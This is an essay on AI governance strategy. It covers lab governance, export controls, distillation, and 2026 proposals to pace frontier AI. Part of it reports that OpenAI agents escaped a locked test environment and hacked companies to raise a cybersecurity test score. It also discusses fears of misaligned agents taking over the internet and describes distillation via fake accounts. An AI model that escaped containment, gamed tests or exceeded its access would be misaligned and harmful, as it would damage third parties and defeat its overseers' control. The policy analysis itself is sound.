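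The trust has changed who sits on the board, choosing directors such as Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. But there is no public case of the trust changing how Anthropic trained a model or when the company released one. The trust may become much more powerful later, because its share has no expiry date, while the founders' special share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). That could come too late if AGI arrives while most of the founders are still there.

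### Attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

State officials had unusual power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. In the United States, state attorneys general check that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it needed both states to accept any plan to become a more ordinary business.

It also needed the change to keep its investors. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit governance at Tufts University, says investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 on the condition that their money would become debt unless the company restructured. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025, after objections from civic groups and talks with the two attorneys general, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. This is one of the clearest cases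 of outsiders changing an important decision at a leading developer.

The final agreement came in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a business that must consider other interests besides those of its shareholders. The agreement attached three main conditions on governance and safety:

- The foundation appoints every member of the business's board.
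- On questions of safety and security, that board must consider only OpenAI's mission and leave financial interests aside.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can require measures to reduce risks, potentially including stopping a release.

Ebrahim argues that by accepting a 26% stake, the foundation gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. This seems to confuse ownership with control, because a body that appoints all the directors can have a great deal of power with a small share of the profits. His stronger criticism is that the directors were largely supervising themselves, since all but one served on both the foundation's board and the business's when he wrote in early 2026. He also doubts that anyone can hold them to a duty of safety now that OpenAI has dropped "safely" from its official mission statement.

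The conditions give the safety committee a power that OpenAI's directors might need in an emergency, but there is no public case of the committee using it to stop a release. Staff could also resist the committee as they did the board in 2023. Unlike that board, however, the committee could delay a single model without dismissing a popular chief executive.

The attorneys general could demand all this only because OpenAI needed their agreement. Google and Anthropic were never nonprofits, so the same method wouldn't work on them. Even at OpenAI, much of the states' bargaining power depended on a transaction that is now complete.

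### A few concerned employees

Most people who want to influence a developer don't have millions of dollars or a seat on its board, but some could work there. A small group of employees might be able to do useful work even at a company whose leaders care little about safety. They could build inexpensive safeguards, run tests nobody else would bother with, and warn colleagues or the public about what they found. They don't have to convince the leaders that AI could be catastrophic, as long as their proposals take so little money and effort that the leaders don't object.

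Suppose such a group lowers the less careful developer's risk from 40% to 38%. In the earlier two-developer example, total risk falls from 25% to 24%, which is a large effect for a few people. But if their work also makes the company more successful, raising its chance of being first from 50% to 54%, the gain disappears.

80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, takes this danger seriously in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It has surveyed experts several times, and its recommendation is still "it's complicated". It says jobs in alignment, security, testing and safety policy can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is making the world more dangerous. It thinks most other jobs, including those in sales and marketing, mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI closer. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress, though it allows for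 exceptions.

Some safety work also speeds up AI progress, as reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably did. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says people disagree strongly about which research does. It also mentions an argument that slowing AI now could make progress faster and more dangerous later, because computing power would keep accumulating in the meantime.

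The charity is unconvinced when people defend taking a harmful job by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. A company usually makes an offer because it expects that person to do the job better than the next candidate, and the high salaries at AI companies suggest that they are short of talent. Good safety researchers are also hard to replace, which strengthens the case for taking safety jobs.

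Critics of joining a frontier developer also argue that no company has shown it can align an AI much smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change that. They add that the company may keep the best findings to itself, and that it can point to its safety staff as evidence of responsibility while spending most of its resources on making models more capable. In their view, even a safety job helps to legitimize work that nobody should be doing.

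Someone can accept much of this and still take the job. They may believe that every company trying to build superintelligence, including their employer, imposes an unacceptable risk on the world, but that the risk would be higher if they stayed away. This position is consistent as long as the job really lowers the risk and the employee can notice when it no longer does.

That second condition is difficult to meet. Much of the pay comes in shares, so an employee who argues for stopping a project may be arguing against their own financial interest. People are often bad at noticing what influences them, so the money may sway even employees who intend to give most of it away or who say they never think about it when making decisions. Colleagues may influence employees even more than money does. 80,000 Hours reports warnings that people who join a company because it neglects AI risk may come to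 neglect it too. It also notes that some employees stay longer than they think they should because leaving is so expensive. Employees can partly protect themselves, with little effort, by deciding in advance what would make them quit and telling friends outside the company.

Which company they choose also matters. Many safety-minded researchers prefer Anthropic because its leaders already share some of their concerns, which makes it easier to get safety work done. But a company that is already fairly careful has less room to improve. A researcher might reduce total risk more at a less careful company, even while accomplishing half as much, if that company were equally likely to build AGI first and nobody else there was working on the same danger. Few people seem to choose employers this way, perhaps because it means working for leaders they distrust.

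### Resignations and refusals

Employees have the most power when many of them want the same thing. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman, and they got him reinstated within days. A handful of safety researchers couldn't credibly make a threat of that size. The staff were also trying to keep a popular leader, and they might not do the same to delay a profitable model.

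Several safety-focused employees resigned from OpenAI in spring 2024. 80,000 Hours suggests that resigning or complaining internally may improve a company's culture, but that in many cases it probably makes no difference or could backfire. Resigning also removes someone who cared about safety from the company making the decisions. It is most useful when the person leaving knows something important and can tell others.

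OpenAI had made that harder by using financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreements existed. The terms became public in May 2024, and pressure from a few former employees and a public outcry led OpenAI to abandon them. The change made later warnings easier, though it didn't directly make any model safer. Current employees can also speak out, as those who signed an open letter in July 2026 did.

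### Customers and public pressure

The same episode shows what public pressure can do. The practice was easy to understand and hard to defend, and ending it cost little. Safety decisions are usually less visible. Customers can't see how long a company tested a model, and they rarely learn about a version it held back, so they have trouble rewarding caution even if they want to.

Some large customers want fewer restrictions. In early 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws after a dispute over its limits on military use of its models. A customer that large can make it expensive for a developer to keep its principles. There is no comparably clear case of customers getting a leading developer to delay a model because they thought it unsafe.

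## Slow the developers thought less careful

Changing a developer from the inside requires a board seat, a job or at least somebody there who will listen, but slowing it from the outside doesn't. For example, a government can limit how many chips a Chinese company buys without persuading anyone at that company that AI is dangerous.

Dario Amodei made the case for this in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025. He said a country can stay ahead by speeding itself up, which leaves less time for care, or by holding its rival back, which leaves more. If the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead making its own models safe and still be ahead. If the two were level, neither could easily wait. He admitted that the plan might be futile, but said it was his best guess.

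Slowing a rival can lengthen a lead considerably. Suppose the rival is six months behind, and a new restriction cuts its speed by a third. It now needs nine months to reach the leader's present capability. If the restriction holds and the leader keeps its pace, the lead grows to 15 months within a year.

The lead in Amodei's example belongs to a country, though. The top American companies are only weeks apart, so a lead over China gives them time for safety only if they slow down together. Amodei's answer was that one law can bind all of these companies, whereas no law binds both the United States and China. He also thought a comfortable lead would remove a good argument against such a law, that it would let China overtake the United States. His plan therefore needs both export controls and a domestic law, and export controls would do much less for safety without the law.

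### Chips and chipmaking tools

Developers train frontier models on hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. American companies design the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. A company with fewer chips can train fewer and smaller models and run fewer of the experiments that developers use to find more efficient training methods. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that a chip shortage therefore also slows the discoveries that might make up for it.

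Export controls on chips can work even if some chips get through. Amodei thought the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips in early 2025, some of them smuggled, and said the controls were never designed to prevent purchases of that size. A million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a purchase that large is much harder to hide.

The rules also have to cover the right chips. The 2022 controls restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast data exchange with other chips. Nvidia produced the H800, which stayed within the limit by exchanging data more slowly, and developers found ways to train models despite the slower exchange. A 2023 rule closed the gap, but many H800s had presumably reached China by then.

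Limits on chipmaking tools may last longer than limits on finished chips. In the Senate testimony *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, pointed out that a country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips but needs a full set of tools to keep making its own. The most advanced machines for printing circuits come only from the Dutch company ASML, so these limits depend on cooperation from the Netherlands and other allies.

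Nvidia objects that every chip it can't sell in China creates demand for its Chinese competitor Huawei. Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but called this "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output in 2027 will provide only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s should find export controls much less attractive, since by then the controls might mainly have helped China build its own chip industry.

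### Overseas data centers

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips can rent them abroad. Anthropic's paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models in Southeast Asian data centers. This was possible because US law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this route. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters of advanced chips need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

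"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100 has nearly 16,000 of these units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier model needs. Linked data centers count as one, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites. Owners of chips already abroad also need a license to start using them for such customers. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers.

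In 2025 Amodei worried less about rented chips than about exported ones. A government can cut off access to rented chips immediately, while a company that owns chips can train one model after another. But a company that rents chips keeps any model it has finished training, and he thought large-scale renting would eventually have to stop.

### Distillation and bans on service

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A rival can also distill a leading developer's model by opening many accounts, asking difficult questions and training on the answers, which gives it some of that model's capability without paying to develop it. According to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that about 24,000 fake accounts had made 16 million requests to its Claude models. That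 averages fewer than 700 requests per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary heavy users.

The simplest defense is to refuse service. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on use in China to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Some developers also hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which is especially useful for training other models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a safeguard that Anthropic introduced in October 2026 to restrict users from editing a conversation's history, because such edits can expose the hidden reasoning.

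None of this stops a rival from buying conversations that other people have had with the model. Martindale (2026) calls this route "elusive" in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. A House Homeland Security Committee investigation (2026) found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

Existing US law is poorly suited to dealing with foreign distillation. Huxiu explains that prosecutors can't easily reach people overseas under the computer fraud law, and that a trade secrets case would have to link particular outputs to a competitor's capability. In July, it reported that the House had passed a bill to punish foreign distillers through export controls and sanctions. In November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to enact the bill, arguing in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*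 that it would buy time to develop American models safely. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a separate bipartisan bill would have a federal agency write guidance on the problem.

Distillation also poses a safety risk regardless of who leads, because a distilled model can pick up a dangerous skill without the safeguards the original model's developer added. Stopping distillation keeps that skill out of unprotected models, even if the rival is too far behind to build AGI first.

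### Securing weights and publishing less

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who obtains them has the finished model, so a single theft or open release could wipe out a lead that took months to build. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he didn't want a very powerful model to reach China by either route.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for strong security standards for model weights, including regular attempts by testers to break in. The US government has no comparable export rule. It created a control on some model weights in January 2025, said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the larger rule containing that control, and formally removed the control in November 2026.

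Ideas are harder to protect than model weights because researchers remember them and change jobs. A developer can also publish less, but that can keep safety methods from rivals who would use them. Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. A developer can try to publish its safety research and keep the rest secret, but some work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, is both safety and capabilities research.

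Of these measures, securing model weights seems the easiest to defend. It protects against theft by criminals as well as competitors, denies no one anything they have a right to, and doesn't require anyone to decide which rival is careless.

### Slowing a rival at home

Export controls don't slow a careless company in the country that imposes them. Safety laws might, even if they treat every company alike. For example, a law that requires two months of testing before release would delay only the companies that weren't already doing those tests.

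Amodei proposes such a law in his June essay. Outside testers would examine the most capable models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A law that only blocks release may still let a company use a dangerous model in its own research, which matters a great deal if that research leads to AGI.

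Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, so a careless developer should expect to pay more. However, a company cannot pay more than it owns and may not exist after a catastrophe, so liability is weakest as a deterrent against the worst outcomes.

Governments can also refuse to buy from a careless developer, but a government may want fewer restrictions, as the US defense secretary did in his dispute with Anthropic. Lawsuits can take up a rival's time and money, but they may be decided on issues other than safety, as Elon Musk's case against OpenAI was.

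Skilled researchers can refuse to work for a company they distrust. If enough of them did, it would have trouble hiring. But for each company, a researcher has to choose between boycotting it to slow it down and joining it to improve it.

### Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028, when the company expects AI powerful enough to transform the economy. In the better one, the United States has tightened chip controls, cracked down on distillation and spread American AI through the world's economies. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. In the worse one, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's government gains a military and economic advantage by putting those models to use faster. According to the paper, the actual American lead in May 2026 was "at least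 several months".

Anthropic gives two main reasons for wanting the longer lead. Repression has always depended on people willing to carry it out, and powerful AI could replace those people. A close race would also push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments afraid to regulate.

The paper doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. It says the lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but doesn't say how much of that time American companies should spend on safety, which was the point of Amodei's 2025 example. It also recommends faster adoption and more exports of American AI, which would help American companies earn more and probably build their next models sooner. The program as a whole would therefore speed up American companies as well as slow their rivals.

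In late 2026 Anthropic backed three bills that would write much of this into law:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

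By December 9 all three were in the House's final version of the annual defense bill, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from that year's bill.

An 18-month ban starting at the end of 2026 would run until mid-2028, so it could expire just when Anthropic expects the lead to matter most. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of Nvidia's H200, which the US still allows into China case by case. Chhabra had asked senators to resist sales of H200-class chips too.

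### Threats to disable a rival's project

The most forceful way to slow a developer is for a state to interfere with its work or threaten to. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this "Threat of Sabotage". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. They compare it to "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", from the 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*. If each country expects its rivals to disable any of its AI projects that might give it a decisive advantage, none has much reason to rush. The threat alone might keep progress slow, even if the countries don't trust each other.

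For this to work, states need to see what their rivals are building and be able to disrupt it. Barnett and Scher think states can probably do both while frontier training requires many thousands of chips, but they think this could change. The projects would also need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for other governments to break through, which conflicts with the case for securing model weights as tightly as possible.

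The main objection is that sabotage can lead to escalation. A country that loses an important project may retaliate, and it may not know whether the attack was a limited warning or the start of a war. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. The strategy also doesn't favor careful developers. The country that is behind has the most reason to threaten the leader, even if the leader is more careful.

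### Who decides which developer is less careful

Export controls restrict developers based on where they are headquartered. A careful Chinese company faces the same limits as a reckless one, while a reckless American company can buy all the chips it can afford. The officials who write the controls also work for a government that has an interest in its own country winning.

Chhabra's testimony partly answers this. Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with the country's military and intelligence services, so even a careful Chinese developer might be unable to stop its government from misusing its model. This is a reasonable argument about who would end up with the power. But if the main worry is technical failure, it doesn't justify slowing a Chinese company that is better at alignment than its American rivals.

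Domestic safety laws can avoid much of this problem by applying the same tests to every company, so that no official has to decide in advance which companies are careless. But whoever designs the tests still has a lot of influence over which companies fail, so Amodei's proposal includes safeguards against political favoritism.

### Companies that ask for limits on their rivals

A company that says its rivals are dangerous would usually profit if the government slowed them down. In July 2026, critics accused Anthropic of lobbying to ban models with openly released weights, a category in which Chinese developers are strong competitors. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* that Amodei denied it.

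Anthropic's defenders can point to what it has given up for its position. Chhabra told senators that by refusing Chinese-owned customers, Anthropic had put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest". In September 2026 the company also left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that opposed the three chip bills. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI and Nvidia among the group's members. Google and OpenAI also compete with Chinese developers, so a wish to hold back competitors can't fully explain why Anthropic took the opposite side. But the ban on Chinese-owned customers also protects Anthropic's business by making distillation harder. Opponents such as Nvidia, meanwhile, have their own sales to protect.

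A better test is whether a company supports rules that would limit its own models. Anthropic did worse on this test in October, when its draft of a federal safety bill leaked. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, because the government would have to show that the harm was imminent. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft.

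A company's self-interest is a good reason to discount its estimates of how careless its rivals are and how much a restriction would help, but it doesn't make the argument for the restriction wrong. Chip controls would have the same effect on Chinese training whoever asked for them, and conservative groups with no AI models to sell also support the bills.

### The hostility that slowing creates

A country that loses access to chips is unlikely to see the restriction as a safety measure. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September it warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Such hostility could make an agreement on AI safety harder to reach, and the curbs give China a reason to suspect that any American safety proposal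 is another attempt to hold it back.

Anthropic replies that a large American lead makes useful talks with China more likely, because it gives the United States more influence. Amodei had also heard that China showed little interest in talks on AI safety before the latest restrictions. He thinks that only very strong evidence of danger would persuade both countries to stop, and that such evidence might persuade them even if relations were bad.

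Influence of this kind depends on offering China something in return, and chips are the obvious choice. Yet Anthropic wants to keep and tighten the controls on them. Amodei's June essay suggests a way to resolve this conflict through a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and gradually admits other countries that meet its standards on safety and repression. China's government would have to give up much of its surveillance system to join, so the offer may do more to win over undecided countries than to reassure Beijing.

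## Slow all frontier developers, whichever is ahead

Founding a careful developer and slowing a careless one both make sense only if developers differ enough for it to matter which one builds AGI first. Some people think the pace of development matters more. If every company is moving too fast to make its models safe, a different leader would have the same problem, and it would be better to slow them all down.

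Slowing all developers avoids having to judge which are careless. But it requires far more people to cooperate, and it achieves nothing if the developers waste the extra time.

### The general case for slowing down

Until a few years ago, even people who feared AI rarely proposed slowing it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thought this was a mistake. People around her would try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but they dismissed persuading others not to build a dangerous one as hopelessly ambitious. She had no firm view on whether slowing AI was right, though her first guess was a strong "probably", and she wanted people to think about it properly before rejecting it.

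Many of them assumed that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Grace replied with cases in which people had. As far as she knew, hardly anyone anywhere was pursuing human cloning, even though countries had no explicit agreement to avoid it. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Neglect can also hold back a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed mold's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

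These cases show that economic pressure is weaker than people often suppose, but it may still be too strong to allow a slowdown in AI, where several very rich companies are weeks apart and have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars. The vaccine ban is also an uncomfortable precedent, because a great many people may have died as a result of the delay.

Grace also argued that coordination doesn't always need a treaty. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand because they know it would do them no good. Likewise, if developers believed that a certain kind of model would probably kill them, they wouldn't need much persuading not to build it.

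Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, develops this point in an essay on "capability restraint". He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if the rival does. If humanity survives, the country that built it first shapes the future. If neither country rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the future is somewhere between what the two countries want.

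If the rival is rushing, it is better to rush too, because winning is both safer and better for you. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If extinction counts as 0 and a future shaped by your country counts as 1, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of the compromise future. Holding back is then better as long as the compromise is worth more than about 0.56.

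Carlsmith's example is what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side does best by copying the other, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Two countries in a stag hunt will both race if each is certain the other will. Carlsmith accepts that a leader who doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway, which is the problem Holden Karnofsky saw among AI companies.

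A company can slow down alone, either by using up its lead or by dropping out. But a lead of a few weeks allows only a short delay, and dropping out doesn't remove the danger from other companies. Carlsmith is therefore more interested in collective restraint. He thinks national laws are more likely to achieve it than international agreements, but he is fairly pessimistic even about national laws. He thinks a company whose product might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

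International restraint has its own dangers: it could concentrate power in whoever controls AI development, give ground to authoritarian governments, or leave a backlog of unused progress that reaches an unprepared world all at once. He mainly wants humanity to be able to slow down if the evidence gets worse, and he disagrees with people who would abandon technical safety research to campaign for this.

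### The claim that no developer is careful enough

Some people argue that even a very careful developer would fail, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that developers train AI models rather than designing them piece by piece, so developers can't reliably choose what goals a model ends up with, and that a well-meaning company using the same methods would have the same problem.

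If this is right, the developers are almost equally risky, and helping the careful one win achieves almost nothing. Money and talent spent on putting it ahead would be better spent on stopping the race.

Some senior people at the leading companies accept part of the argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in early September 2026 that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on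 track" to have one.

Their statements don't show that a careful developer would fail. Pachocki objected to maximum speed, and someone who puts the risk a little above 10% still thinks survival is likely. But Hubinger is in a good position to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and many people consider Anthropic the most careful of the leading companies.

People who think no developer is careful enough often conclude that a company should stop even if its rivals don't. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 isn't enough, he says, because the driver needs to stop. He supports the position called SURA, "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

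The writer Scott Alexander has argued against this approach. Grace recounts that he had warned years earlier that criticism of AI progress would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones would build AGI first. That is a serious drawback if careful companies are much safer than the others. If they aren't, the world loses little when one of them stops, and announcing the decision might persuade a government to act.

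### From the employees' letter to the White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, the view that AI development should slow down spread from critics and became common inside the companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, on June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including the AI hosting company Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

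A week later, on July 28, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist among the signatories. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

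The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they wanted only the option of slowing down later, not a pause. More than 1,200 signatures from employees of competing companies are good evidence of worry. But the statement was easy to sign, since it committed their employers to nothing, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

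Amodei asked for more on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those but more capable could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

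- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outsiders, such as the research group METR, ongoing access similar to its employees', so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
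- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei didn't want to halt training. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He thought even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He is aware that delay can also do harm, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

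The heads of the main American competitors agreed within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed by early afternoon. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. These statements didn't commit anyone to a particular speed or date, and the four men hadn't agreed on what "slow" meant.

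President Trump's response was much milder. On September 29 he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of the board in charge of oversight. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

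The accord has no legal force and sets no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The accord did get Meta and xAI to accept outside auditing in principle, which Anthropic could not have achieved by setting an example on its own schedule.

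### The proposals of November 30

On November 30 Amodei published an outline for a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development in general.

The speed limit is the most specific proposal. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The delay would give people time to examine each model before it helped build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

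The government could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This would close the gap left by laws that cover only public release.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which appeared the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

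They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is convenient because a company can calculate it for any model that predicts text. But it doesn't directly measure whether a model can hack a bank or deceive its developers, so someone would still have to decide which score is dangerous.

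Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying "there are no limits", which is a fair description until OpenAI names a limit.

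The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and recommends policy, wants to begin with a pause. Its researcher Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. He says the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies should resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

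Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would likely be a blunder because a country might have to resume later from a worse position. He prefers pacing, or adjusting the speed of progress to how well institutions are coping. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which lets supporters promise benefits it may never bring and opponents attack measures nobody has proposed.

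### How the proposals differ

| Proposal | What it limits | Who enforces it | Must China join? | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No limit on speed, only safety controls | The companies, with auditors they hire | No | No provision |
| Amodei | Use of new models in AI research, and models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities | US government, helped by embedded evaluators | Not at first | Slow by no more than the American lead, and keep export controls |
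| OpenAI | How capable superintelligence becomes relative to people | No enforcer named | Every frontier developer should commit | No penalty named for any developer |
| Lifland | All AI research and development at first, then its pace | US government, then an international agreement | Not for the pause, but probably for a long slowdown | Resume as slowly as possible without losing, and slow China by other means |

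Amodei and Lifland disagree about China mostly because they disagree about how long alignment will take. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, even with AI helping researchers. No American lead is anywhere near that long, so he concludes an agreement with China is probably necessary.

Even Amodei's shorter delay, an extra year, may be longer than the American lead over China. He wrote in September that Chinese projects would overtake American companies if those companies slowed by more than their lead. In May, Anthropic had described that lead as "at least several months". Unless the lead is now much longer, the United States can't safely slow down for a year without tighter export controls or China's cooperation.

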